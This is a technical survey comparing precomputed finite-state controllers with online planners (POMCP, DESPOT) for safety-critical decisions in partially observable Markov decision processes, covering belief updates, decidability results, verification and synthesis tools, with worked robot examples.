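# Precomputed controllers and online planners for safety-critical decisions under partial observability

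## The decision problem and the two ways to solve it

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of a machine that chooses one action after another while chance affects the results and its sensors show only part of its situation. The basic theory comes from operations research in the 1960s and 1970s. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected it to planning research in artificial intelligence. Roboticists now use POMDPs for navigation, automated driving and machines that work alongside people.

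A designer can use such a model in two ways. Before the machine goes into service, a program can compute what the machine should do in every circumstance the model allows and store the answers as a controller. Or the machine can use the model during operation to search for its next action each time it needs one. The choice matters most when a wrong action would cause a collision, which can't be undone.

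### States, observations and beliefs

Kaelbling and colleagues start with the example of a robot in an office building. It has a map, but it sometimes stays put or goes too far when it tries to move, and its sensors sometimes read a corridor as a corner. After a while, the best description of its position may be that it is almost certainly in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. A single best guess with a margin of error cannot represent these two possible locations.

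A POMDP can. Its parts are:

- S, a finite set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment
- A, a finite set of actions
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- Z, a finite set of observations
- O(s′, a, z), the probability of observing z when action a has led to state s′
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s, in problems that have a reward

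The next state depends only on the current state and action, which is the "Markov" in the name. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler O, in which each state produces one fixed observation that several states may share. A POMDP has no separate category for actions that gather information. Stopping to ask for directions takes time and provides information, and driving forward also provides information, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, if a crash reveals a dead end.

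The machine can base its decisions only on its history, which is the sequence of actions so far and the observations that came with them. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. Some policies are randomized, but Chakraborty and colleagues note that randomness doesn't help when the aim is to stay out of bad states forever, so a policy can be a deterministic function from histories to actions.

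That function is too large to write out in full. Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2018), in *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*, modelled a robot that crosses a kitchen using four moves and four "look" actions, where each look has two possible results. Twenty steps allow more than 10²¹ different sequences of actions and observations.

A belief compresses the history. It gives each state s a probability b(s), conditional on everything done and observed so far. The compression costs nothing: as Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2008) explain in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, the belief is a "sufficient statistic", so a machine that has the current belief could not choose better by also remembering how it got there. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

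b′(s′) = O(s′, a, z) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(z | b, a)

The sum uses the old probabilities and the transition function to calculate the probability of being in s′ before accounting for the new observation. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states in which z was likely. Dividing by the total probability of observing z makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example small enough to work out by hand. Four cells are in a row, and the third is the goal. A robot can tell whether it is at the goal, but the other three cells look identical to it. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. If the robot runs into the end of the row, it stays where it is. At the start, it has a one-third probability of being in each of the three non-goal cells. It tries to move east and does not see the goal.

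After that move the robot can be in cell 1 only if it slipped west, either from cell 2 or against the wall in cell 1. The probability of this is 0.333 × 0.1 + 0.333 × 0.1, or 0.067. Cell 2 gets 0.333 × 0.9 = 0.3 from successful moves out of cell 1. Cell 4 also gets 0.3, from the robot pushing against the east wall, and the remaining 0.333 is on the goal, cell 3. But the sensors report no goal, so the probability of cell 3 drops to zero. The other three probabilities add up to 0.667, and dividing each by their sum gives the new belief.

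| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After moving east, before any observation | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After observing no goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After a second move east, again no goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

Two observations that seem uninformative have raised the probability of cell 4 from one third to almost three quarters, although the sensors cannot distinguish cell 4 from cell 1. The probabilities of cells 1 and 2 never reach zero, because any of the moves may have failed.

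### Finite-state controllers

Beliefs are compact, but there are infinitely many of them, so a table with one row per belief is no more practical than a table with one row per history. A finite-state controller replaces exact beliefs with a finite set N of memory nodes. It also has a starting node n₀, an action map γ and a node update δ. Each time an observation z arrives while the controller is at node n, the machine carries out the action γ(n, z) and the controller moves to node δ(n, z).

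That is the whole program the machine runs. It computes no probabilities during operation, and each step takes the same short time however long the machine has been running. The controller's nodes must hold everything it needs to remember, such as how many moves the robot has made. A controller with one node has no memory, so the robot does the same thing in every place that looks the same, which Kaelbling and colleagues call "hardly a promising approach". A controller with enough well-chosen nodes can act sensibly on long histories. Because the controller and the POMDP together form an ordinary finite Markov chain, a model checker (a program that computes whether a model satisfies a stated property) can work out the controller's chance of failure before deployment.

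### When the computing happens

Offline synthesis computes a whole policy once, before deployment, while an online planner does a smaller computation before every action.

Offline synthesis computes the policy, checks it and stores it before deployment. At each step during deployment, the controller receives an observation, looks up an action in the stored policy and executes it.

ONLINE PLANNER
 before deployment   build the model
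 step 1              search from current belief > act > observe > update belief
 step 2              search from current belief > act > observe > update belief
 ...
```

Many offline synthesis methods aim for a high expected reward and stop when the policy looks good enough, without verifying it. A controller is called "verified" only when model checking has computed its probability of meeting the safety requirement in the given model.

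The two schedules suit different circumstances. Ross and colleagues report that offline methods often needed more than an hour on large problems, and that even a small change in how the environment behaves means recomputing the full policy, which could take hours or days. Computers are faster now, but such a change still requires recomputing the policy. An online planner considers only what can follow from the current belief, usually by building a tree of possible actions and observations to a limited depth, and some planners can readily handle a changed environment or task. However, the planner must finish computing before the machine needs to move.

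For large models, even the belief update takes too much computation. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) describes how the widely used planner POMCP (Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning) avoids this by approximating the belief with a set of sampled states, called particles. The set can miss a state with a small probability, which is harmless in many tasks but worrying if the missing state is the one with the obstacle in it.

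An online planner also has a policy, in the sense that it would return some action after any history. But it computes the policy one action at a time, so an inspector can't examine the whole policy before deployment. It is also common to combine offline and online planning. Ross and colleagues suggest computing a rough solution offline and using it to guide the online search, so that the planner can search fewer steps ahead.

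### What counts as safe

Most online planners maximise expected reward, so the obvious way to make one avoid bad states is to penalise them. Chakraborty and colleagues show that if entering a bad state gives a reward of −1 and ends the run, and every other step gives 0, then one plus the expected total reward is the probability of staying safe. But planners usually discount the future, multiplying a reward t steps away by λᵗ for some λ below one. With λ = 0.95, a disaster fifty steps ahead counts less than 8 per cent as much as an immediate one. With discounting, one plus the expected reward therefore only approximates the probability of staying safe, although the error can be made as small as desired by choosing λ close enough to one.

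Researchers therefore also state safety requirements directly. The table lists four common ones, which differ more than their names suggest. Pr is the probability under the chosen policy, and b(Bad) and b(Goal) are the total probabilities that a belief b assigns to bad states and goal states, respectively.

| Requirement | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold safety | Avoid bad states forever with probability above α | Pr(never Bad) > α |
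| Almost-sure reach-avoid | Reach the goal with probability one and bad states with probability zero | Pr(reach Goal) = 1 and Pr(reach Bad) = 0 |
| Safe-reachability | Whatever the observations, arrive at a belief that puts the machine at the goal with high probability, passing only through beliefs that make a bad state improbable | For every observation sequence, some step k has bₖ(Goal) > 1 − δ₁, and bᵢ(Bad) < δ₂ for all i < k |
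| Chance constraint | Collect as much reward as possible while the probability of failure stays within a limit | Maximise expected reward subject to Pr(failure) ≤ δ |

Chakraborty and colleagues mainly study threshold safety. It covers the whole infinite future but includes no goal, so a robot that can park somewhere harmless may satisfy it by parking. Adding a goal gives a reach-avoid requirement, which is to reach the goal without first entering a bad state. This requirement can also have a threshold.

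The almost-sure version rules out every possible accident, however improbable. Sheng and colleagues take it from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020). The word "almost" applies only to reaching the goal. A robot whose every move can fail might fail forever and never arrive, and the requirement allows such endless runs as long as their combined probability is zero. It doesn't allow runs that enter a bad state, because any such run does so after finitely many steps, and every finite run that can happen has a probability above zero.

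Therefore, only a belief's support matters, which is the set of states with probability above zero. In an example from Sheng and colleagues, a robot moves one cell too far in a fifth of its moves. Suppose it may be in column 2 or column 3 and there is an obstacle in column 5. It must not go east, because an overshoot from column 3 would hit the obstacle. This is true whether column 3 has probability 0.5 or 0.0005. Tracking only supports simplifies the computation, since a finite model has finitely many of them. Their number can still grow exponentially with the number of states, as *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes.

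Wang and colleagues built a small example to distinguish safe-reachability from the chance constraint, which looks similar. A kitchen robot is about to pick up a cup. Its left hand succeeds with probability 0.9 and hits the storage shelf with probability 0.1. Its right hand succeeds with probability 0.85 and has the same 0.1 probability of a collision. The task requires a success probability above 0.8 and a collision probability below 0.2. A chance constraint of 0.2 allows both hands, and the reward then favours the left. A plain collision penalty of any size also favours the left, because the collision risk is the same for both hands.

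But the robot then checks its hand with an unreliable sensor. If it used the left hand and the sensor reports no cup, the belief becomes 0.28 for a collision and 0.72 for success, and both break the limits. Safe-reachability has to hold after every possible observation, so the robot must use the right hand, which stays within the limits whatever the sensor reports.

The stricter requirement ensures that no observation leaves the robot in a position where the evidence indicates an unacceptable risk, which is useful if something important depends on the next decision. A limit that holds after every observation also holds on average, but a limit on the average can still allow one very bad branch. Wang and colleagues call the stricter requirement a better guarantee of both safety and success. This slightly overstates the benefit, because the robot is no less likely to hit the shelf with its right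 hand and is less likely to end up holding the cup.

### A robot that sees only colours

Chakraborty and colleagues use a grid four cells wide and three high to show how a controller meets a safety threshold. The robot starts at the left end of the middle row. Some cells are bad, and leaving the grid also counts as bad. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot stays put. The robot sees only the colour of its current cell. The whole middle row is grey, and the cell directly above its rightmost cell is blue. The controller must satisfy threshold safety with α = 0.7.

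The robot can safely move back and forth between the blue cell and the grey cell below it forever. Reaching those cells is difficult because a robot in the middle row sees grey whether or not its last move worked, a problem the controller solves by counting.

| Node | Observation | Action | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| n₀ (start) | grey | right | n₁ |
| n₁ | grey | right | n₂ |
| n₂ | grey | right | n₃ |
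| n₃ | grey | up | n₃ |
| n₃ | blue | down | n₃ |

The table leaves out combinations that cannot occur when the first three moves succeed. All three succeed with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and the robot is then in the last grey cell. From there, it moves up when it sees grey and down when it sees blue. If a move fails, it sees the same colour and tries again. Failed moves can no longer do harm, so the robot stays safe forever with probability at least 0.729, which is above 0.7.

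Grey observations carry no information in this row, so the belief after three attempts is just the distribution of the number of successes. It assigns probability 0.729 to the last cell, 0.243 to the cell before it, 0.027 to the next one back and 0.001 to the start. If the robot is not in the last cell, the controller sends it up from the wrong place. The 0.729 figure excludes any such runs that still turn out well.

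The controller needs memory to meet the requirement. A one-node controller that chooses "right" whenever it observes grey drives the robot off the grid once four moves have succeeded. The first four moves all succeed with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, but the requirement allows less than 0.3. Chakraborty and colleagues' program finds the four-node controller, though it can also be found by hand.

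On the same grid, an online planner would maintain the four-number belief (or particles in roughly those proportions) and search again at every step, including each of the endless steps between grey and blue. During those steps, the stored controller keeps track only of its current node, n₃.

On a grid this small either way will do. For safety-critical work Chakraborty and colleagues prefer the precomputed controller. It removes the risk of an execution-time failure, the event that an online planner has no acceptable action to return when one is needed, and it comes with a completed model check and almost no delay. Ross and colleagues make the opposite case for large or changing problems, where computing a whole policy in advance may be out of reach. The comparison turns on four points:

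- guarantees: what each approach can promise, and on what assumptions
- failure during execution: how often an online planner runs out of acceptable actions, and what the machine does then
- decision time: how long each choice takes, set against the time the task allows
- the value of verification: how much a probability computed in a model is worth when the machine operates outside it

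## Theory: what can be proved about a controller before it is used

The case for precomputed controllers is that checking a controller is far easier than finding one. A program can compute the safety of a given finite-state controller in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the model and the controller. Whether a safe enough policy exists is undecidable, meaning no program can answer the question correctly for every model. Offline synthesis therefore generates candidate controllers by any method that seems promising and relies on the check alone for its guarantee.

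### Checking a finished controller

A controller's current node and the true state together determine the next action. Since no choice of action remains, the POMDP and the controller form a product Markov chain, whose states are pairs (s, n) of a true state and a node. Suppose that each state s produces one fixed observation z(s), as in the models of Chakraborty and colleagues. At (s, n), the controller selects the action a = γ(n, z(s)) and moves to the node n′ = δ(n, z(s)). The chain then moves to (s′, n′) with probability T(s, a, s′).

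Let x(s, n) be the probability that the machine ever enters a bad state, starting from that pair. These probabilities satisfy:

- x(s, n) = 1 if s is a bad state
- x(s, n) = 0 if no sequence of possible moves leads from (s, n) to a bad state
- x(s, n) = Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · x(s′, n′) for every other pair

The probability of staying safe forever is 1 − x(s₀, n₀), where s₀ is the starting state.

Suppose a delivery cart must climb a ramp to a dock, where it can stand safely forever. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, leaves the cart at the bottom with probability 0.08 and tips it over with probability 0.02. If the cart is still at the bottom, the controller tries again. The probability x that the cart eventually tips over, over any number of attempts from the bottom, satisfies x = 0.02 + 0.08x, so x = 0.02/0.92, or about 0.022. The equation for the dock would be x = x, which any number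 satisfies, so the program must first search the chain for pairs that cannot lead to a bad state and set their values to zero.

There is one linear equation for each pair of state and controller node, or |S| × |N| in all, and most involve only a few other pairs. The controller can't see the true state, but the checker can go through every possible state, so it avoids the infinite set of beliefs that makes planning hard.

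### Why finding one is harder

Chakraborty and colleagues credit Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) with proving that threshold safety is undecidable. Chatterjee (2009) proved in *Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* that the problem stays undecidable even if the machine has no observations, in which case a policy is just a fixed sequence of actions.

The proof turns Post's correspondence problem, which no program can solve in general, into a question about such sequences. In this puzzle, each tile carries one string of digits above another, and the player has an unlimited supply of each kind of tile and tries to lay tiles in a row so that the top and bottom rows read the same. With the tiles 1 over 101, 10 over 00, and 011 over 11, the order first, third, second, third gives 101110011 in both rows. For other sets of tiles, the shortest solution may be extremely long, or there may be none.

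Fijalkow (2017), in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*, gives a short version of the argument. Put a binary point in front of each row, so that each becomes a number between 0 and 1. It is possible to build a small model whose actions are the tiles and whose probability of success after a sequence w is

A(w) = ½ · top(w) + ½ · (1 − bottom(w)).

This equals ½ exactly when the rows match, apart from a technicality about final zeros. The next step is to run the model alongside a copy with success and failure swapped, and count a run as successful only if both succeed. The probability of success is then A(w) · (1 − A(w)), which reaches ¼ only when A(w) = ½. A program that could decide whether some sequence of actions succeeds with probability at least ¼ could therefore solve every tile puzzle. Chatterjee adapts the construction to safety by adding a stop action that sends the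 machine to a permanently safe or permanently bad state, and by setting the probabilities so that never stopping gives no advantage.

Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable, because there are only finitely many plans to compare, but it remains hard. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete. Problems in this class can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but the known algorithms for the hardest of them take exponential time. With full observation, the same problem can be solved in polynomial time. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, looking only for the best policy with a short description lowers the complexity of the finite-horizon problem to NP^PP, but the hardest problems in that class still have no known polynomial-time algorithm.

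### Finite memory is enough

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if some policy stays safe with probability above α, then some finite-state controller does too (Theorem 1). Because a policy can depend on the whole history, without this result there might be models in which every safe enough policy needs unlimited memory, and offline synthesis could not produce a safe enough controller for them.

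The proof uses secure sets of states. A set is secure if a controller can avoid bad states forever with certainty, given only that the current state is in the set. Finite memory is enough, because the controller only needs to track which states are still possible. Deciding whether the possible starting states form a secure set is EXPTIME-complete, according to *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013), so the computation always finishes but can take exponential time.

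*Revelations* (2024) shows that if a set is not secure, then under any policy at least one of its states can lead to a bad state within 2^|S| − 1 steps. If p is the smallest non-zero transition probability in the model, the chance of failure from that state is at least η = p^(2^|S| − 1). This lower bound may be tiny, but it is the same for every policy.

Take any policy that beats α and follow one of its runs that stays safe forever. As observations accumulate, the probability that the run will stay safe, given the observations so far, tends to one by Lévy's zero–one law. Pick a small number ε and ignore every state whose probability under the belief is below ε. Once the probability of staying safe exceeds 1 − εη, the remaining states must form a secure set, since otherwise the chance of failure would be at least εη.

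This gives a recipe for the finite-memory controller:

1. Follow the original policy for d steps and remember the whole history.
2. Discard the states with probability below ε.
3. If the remaining states form a secure set, follow the controller that keeps the machine safe from there. If not, do anything.

The new controller is slightly less safe than the original policy, both because a discarded state may be the true one and because some safe runs have not settled down by step d. If ε is small enough and d is large enough, the total loss of safety is smaller than the margin by which the original policy exceeded α. The counting controller for the coloured grid has roughly this form, with three blind moves followed by a safe loop.

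Chakraborty and colleagues' proof is shorter than the one above but has a gap. It assumes that a machine that stays safe forever must at some point reach a belief from which it can be certain of staying safe, which is not always true. Suppose a component is sound or cracked with equal probability and looks the same either way. A cracked component breaks with probability one half at each step. If the component is sound, the machine stays safe forever, but its belief always assigns some probability to a crack, so it never reaches that certainty. The theorem still holds, because the argument above does not need the assumption.

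The theorem gives no practical bound on the size of the controller, which may need a separate node for every history of up to d steps.

### When a search can stop

A program can list all finite-state controllers in order of size and check each one. If a controller that beats α exists, the program will eventually find it. If none exists, the program will run forever, and the failed checks alone can never rule out that a later controller will pass.

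For pure safety there is a partial remedy. The best probability of staying safe for the next d steps is computable, and it is an upper bound on any policy's probability of staying safe forever. As d grows, this bound falls towards the best probability achievable over the infinite future. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2020) proves that such upper bounds and matching lower bounds converge to the same value, so a program can approximate the best safety probability to any precision. A program searching the list of controllers can also compute the upper bound for increasing d, and stop once it is at or below α, because no policy can then exceed α. This eventually happens whenever the best achievable probability is below α. If the best is exactly α, no policy exceeds the threshold, but the bound may approach α forever without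 reaching it.

So threshold safety is undecidable only because of exact ties, which would rarely matter in engineering. An engineer who asks for a safety probability of 0.99 can usually accept an answer accurate to 0.0001. The practical obstacle is the time needed to look far enough ahead.

A requirement to reach a goal is harder to prove. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that no algorithm can always distinguish a model where the best probability of reaching the goal is above two thirds from one where it is below one third. A machine that has not reached the goal after d steps may still reach it later, so looking further ahead does not always bring the upper limit down to the true value. Reach-avoid requirements with a threshold have the same problem, because plain reachability is the special case with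 no bad states.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| How safe is this finite-state controller? | Polynomial time |
| How well can any policy do over a limited number of steps? | PSPACE-complete |
| Can any policy stay safe forever with certainty? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can any policy stay safe forever with probability above α? | Undecidable |
| What is the best probability of staying safe, within a chosen error? | Computable |
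| What is the best probability of reaching a goal, within a chosen error? | No general algorithm |

Fijalkow and colleagues also found a class of models, called posterior-deterministic POMDPs, for which the last answer improves. Their algorithm approximates the best probability of reaching a goal in these models to any precision. In a posterior-deterministic POMDP, the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state, so a machine that once learns its state never loses track of it. The class includes models in which the hidden part is a fixed fact, such as which of several sets of transition probabilities is the true one. It excludes models of a robot whose moves can fail without any visible sign, such as the robot on the coloured grid.

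### Synthesis by way of beliefs

Practical synthesis programs are designed to find good controllers quickly, but they do not guarantee an answer for every model. One family of methods computes the value of each belief.

Point-based value iteration represents a plan by a vector α with one entry per state, where α(s) is the expected reward of following the plan from s. (This α has nothing to do with the safety threshold.) The plan's value at a belief b is the weighted average Σₛ b(s)α(s), and the machine follows whichever stored plan has the highest value at its current belief. To improve the collection at b, the program considers each action a. For each observation z that might follow, it computes the next belief and finds the best stored vector for it, α_z. It combines these into a new vector:

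α_new(s) = R(s, a) + λ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Σ_z O(s′, a, z) α_z(s′)

It then keeps the new vector for the action that does best at b. The point-based method improves the plans only at a sample of beliefs. An exact method would have to do this for all beliefs and could end up with exponentially many vectors.

The choice of which beliefs to sample matters a lot. SARSOP, which Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee published in 2008, concentrates on beliefs that a near-optimal policy would reach. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each belief. Starting from the initial belief, it repeatedly chooses the action with the highest upper bound and an observation after which the two bounds are still far apart. Once it has gone deep enough, it works back along the path, improving the vectors at each belief. It also discards vectors and branches that can no longer matter, and it stops when the gap between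 the bounds at the initial belief is small.

That gap is a valid guarantee about discounted reward, but it is not a conservative guarantee of safety, because discounting makes a policy look safer than it is. Using the stored policy also requires tracking the exact belief during operation. A designer who wants a verified controller must still convert the vectors into a finite-state controller and check it.

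Storm, a probabilistic model checker, can work with undiscounted probabilities directly. It starts from the initial belief and computes every belief that can follow each action and observation, then every belief that can follow those. Because this would usually go on forever, it cuts the exploration off at some point and assigns a value to each belief at the edge. To find a value for a belief b, it assumes that the machine will switch there to some simple fixed controller. The linear equations for that controller give p(s, n), the probability of reaching the target from state s and node n. The cut-off value is then

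V(b) = maxₙ Σₛ b(s) · p(s, n).

The explored beliefs and their cut-off values form a finite, fully observed problem, which Storm solves for the best action at each belief. The machine can achieve the resulting probability by following the chosen actions and then switching to the fixed controller. This combined policy is easy to store as a finite-state controller, with one node for each explored belief plus the nodes of the fixed controller.

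The result then depends on the fallback. If the fallback eventually drives the machine into a bad state from every belief at the edge, runs that reach the edge add nothing to the computed value, however well they have gone until then. Storm can also compute upper bounds by a separate approximation, but Fijalkow and colleagues note that, in general, the two bounds are not guaranteed to meet.

### Synthesis by searching controllers

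PAYNT, a synthesis tool that uses Storm as its checker, searches directly over controllers. It starts with one-node controllers and adds memory when it has exhausted the current size. With four actions and three observations, the number of candidate controllers of the kind used on the coloured grid grows from 64 with one node to about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ with four.

PAYNT evaluates a whole family of controllers at once. It builds a fully observed model in which each step can follow a different member of the family. This allows more freedom than any single member has, so the best result in the model is an upper limit for all of them. If the limit is below the value of the best controller found so far, PAYNT discards the whole family after one calculation. Otherwise it checks the choices that produce this best result. If they are consistent with a single controller, that controller is the best in the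 family. If they conflict, PAYNT splits the family and repeats the process on the parts.

*Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) describes a small test model whose best controller has three nodes. PAYNT covered about 20 billion candidates with 545 model checks. It found the best controller after 105 checks and used the other 440 to prove that no better three-node controller exists. Such a proof does not cover controllers with four nodes.

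The weaknesses of Storm and PAYNT are different. Storm handles policies with a lot of memory well but needs a good fallback, while PAYNT finds compact controllers but struggles when the task needs many nodes. SAYNT, the program that Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced, alternates between them:

1. PAYNT searches for a controller, for 60 seconds by default.
2. Storm explores beliefs for 10 seconds and uses PAYNT's controller as its fallback.
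3. If Storm's controller is better, SAYNT counts how many different actions it uses after each observation, and gives PAYNT at least that much memory for that observation.
4. PAYNT resumes its search and first tries controllers that use only the actions that Storm's policy chose.

The user can take the best controller found so far at any time. On the small test model, guidance from a belief-based policy cut the number of model checks by a factor of ten.

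Passing a controller in just one direction between Storm and PAYNT already helps. The table gives the probability of reaching the target in four models and an upper limit on that probability for any policy. In the drone models, Storm used PAYNT's controller as its fallback and ran for at most five minutes. In the refuelling models, where a rover must cross a grid without running out of fuel, PAYNT used the result of a one-second run of Storm.

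| Model | States | PAYNT alone | Storm alone | One helping the other | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, smaller | 1,226 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Drone, larger | about 13,000 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Refuelling, smaller | 208 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Refuelling, larger | 6,834 | below 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.99 |

The full loop raised the result for the larger refuelling model to 0.24. Across the benchmarks, SAYNT's gain over the better of the two separate tools ranged from almost nothing to more than 40 per cent, and it was usually greater on larger models. The gain was clearest on an artificial model that the researchers built to be hard for both tools, where the aim is to reach a target in as few steps as possible. When run alone, Storm found a controller that needs 18,870 steps on average, and PAYNT found one that needs 8,223. SAYNT found an optimal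 controller, which needs 4,805.

SAYNT also used a quarter to a third of the memory that Storm used on its own, and it can produce controllers of different sizes. For the larger drone model, one controller takes about 237,000 units of storage and succeeds with probability 0.96, while another takes 6,400 units and succeeds with probability 0.90. Choosing the smaller one raises the chance of missing the target from 4 to 10 per cent, which would be a serious drawback in a safety-critical task.

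All these controllers have a computed probability of success, but it is not necessarily high. On the smaller drone model, the controller succeeds with probability 0.97 and no controller can exceed 0.98, so there is little left to gain. On the larger refuelling model, the best possible probability is somewhere between 0.24 and 0.99. The task may be so hard that no controller can do much better than 0.24, or the search may have missed an excellent controller.

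In a preliminary comparison in *Search and Explore*, SARSOP beat SAYNT on most benchmarks with ordinary discount factors. SAYNT did better when discount factors were very close to one and many beliefs were reachable, conditions closer to the safety problem. In those cases SARSOP often failed to improve on its starting plans.

### What verification adds to testing

A designer could run a controller many times instead of solving the equations. If it fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest failure rate compatible with n failure-free runs at the 95 per cent confidence level. For large n, this rate is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.

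Three hundred runs without a failure support a failure rate below about one in a hundred. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about three million such runs, or more than five and a half years of continuous operation at one minute per run. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million runs. Simulation can be much faster, but the test then also depends on a model.

Testing is also less reliable when it is part of a search, because the 3/n rule applies to a single controller chosen before the test. If a program tests a thousand controllers that all have a failure rate of 3/n, about fifty will pass every test by luck, and the program will pick one of those. PAYNT's search covered billions of candidates. Model checking avoids this problem because it computes each controller's failure probability instead of estimating it, so the result is valid however many candidates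 are checked.

The probability of a rare failure is no harder to compute than that of a common one. If the cart on the ramp tips over with probability 0.00000002 per attempt instead of 0.02, there is still one equation to solve. But many programs solve it by repeated approximation, and Bertrand and colleagues point out that a sequence can converge without providing any rule for when to stop. A program that stops too early can underestimate the probability of failure, so one used for safety-critical work should compute upper and lower bounds or solve the equations exactly.

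However, the computed probability holds only for the model. If the real cart tips over twice as often as the model assumes, it is about twice as dangerous as the certificate indicates, even though the calculation is correct. Runs on the real cart include the effects of its actual wheels, sensors and ramp, even if the model gets them wrong. A few thousand such runs can't establish a rate of one in a million, but they can expose a badly wrong model.

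## Theory: what sampling guarantees about a decision made online

Model checking a stored controller gives one number that covers the machine's whole run, provided the model is right. An online planner has no complete policy to check, so the theorems about online planners concern how close the search's estimate of an action's value is to the true value, and how much computing it takes to get that close. Most cover POMCP and DESPOT, two planners that judge an action by simulating what might follow it.

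### One decision by POMCP

Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010), introduced POMCP. Suppose a warehouse robot has reached a blind junction, where it can cross or wait. The robot's belief is a set of 1,000 particles, and 50 of them have a forklift close by. POMCP also keeps a tree of possible histories. For each history h, it stores the number of simulations N(h) that have reached it. For each action a after h, it stores a count N(ha) and the average total reward V(ha) that followed. It repeats these steps until its time is up:

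1. Pick a particle at random and treat it as the true state.
2. While the simulated history is still in the tree, choose the action with the highest score V(ha) + c·√(ln N(h) / N(ha)). Run the simulator to get a next state, an observation and a reward.
3. When the simulation leaves the tree, add one node for the new history.
4. Continue with a simple rule, such as random actions, until discounting makes further rewards negligible.
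5. Go back up the path, add one to each count and update each average.

Steps 2 to 5 are usually called selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation. The square root in step 2 is an upper-confidence bonus, which is large for actions with few tries. Suppose an accident has a reward of −1 and everything else has a reward of 0. Crossing has led to 4 accidents in 80 simulations, and waiting has led to 2 in 20. Crossing has the higher average, −0.05 compared with −0.10. But with c = 1 the scores are 0.19 for crossing and 0.38 for waiting, so POMCP tries waiting in the next simulation. The logarithm keeps growing, so POMCP never permanently abandons an action. When time runs out, it returns the action with the highest average, without the bonus.

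The robot waits and hears an engine. To update the belief, POMCP picks an old particle at random, simulates waiting, and keeps the resulting state only if the simulated observation is also an engine noise. It repeats this until it has enough new particles. If the robot hears an engine with probability 0.8 when a forklift is close and 0.1 otherwise, about 30 per cent of the new particles will contain a forklift, which is what Bayes' rule gives. Refilling the set takes about 7,400 attempts, because most simulated observations don't match. POMCP saves some of this work by reusing particles the search already stored under the observed history. It then discards the rest of the tree.

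### One decision by DESPOT

*DESPOT* (Determinized Sparse Partially Observable Tree; Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) fixes all the randomness before the search begins. It draws K scenarios, often 500, each with a start state drawn from the belief and a random number between 0 and 1 for each future step. If a move works with probability 0.9, it works in a given scenario whenever that step's number is below 0.9. Any sequence of actions then has one outcome per scenario, so the planner can compare all plans on the same K scenarios.

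The resulting tree includes every action but only the observations that occur in at least one scenario. With four actions, ten observations and a depth of five steps, a full tree has about 102 million nodes in its bottom layer, while a tree built from 500 scenarios has at most 512,000.

DESPOT usually builds only part of this smaller tree. At each node it keeps lower and upper bounds on the best value achievable in the scenarios. The lower bound comes from simulating a default policy, such as always stopping. The upper bound can come from an easier problem in which the machine sees its true state. As in SARSOP, the search follows the action with the highest upper bound and then the observation that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty. It expands the node it reaches and recomputes the bounds back up to the root. It stops when the bounds at the root are close enough or time runs out,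 and returns the action with the best lower bound.

A plan chosen because it did well in 500 scenarios may suit only those scenarios. DESPOT therefore maximises V̂(π) − ρ|π|, where V̂(π) is the average reward of plan π over the scenarios, |π| is the number of decision points in the plan, and ρ is a constant. With this penalty, called regularisation, a larger plan is preferred to a smaller one only if its average reward is higher by more than ρ times the number of extra decision points.

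Ye and colleagues give an example in which the planner can choose a bad action without the size penalty. An adventurer can drive across rough ground towards a treasure, whose value is reported by a noisy sensor, but each move has a 0.5 chance of wrecking the vehicle. The best policy is to stay put. The planner always did so when the sensor had two possible readings, but with fifty it chose to drive in about half of 1,000 sampled trees.

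The 500 scenarios had been split among fifty observations, which left about five in each branch. In any such branch there is a 1 in 32 chance that the next move does no damage in any of the five scenarios, and the search favours branches that look good. The same selection effect lets a bad controller pass its tests when a program tries a thousand controllers. Regularisation raised the average reward from −6.06 to 0, the best possible.

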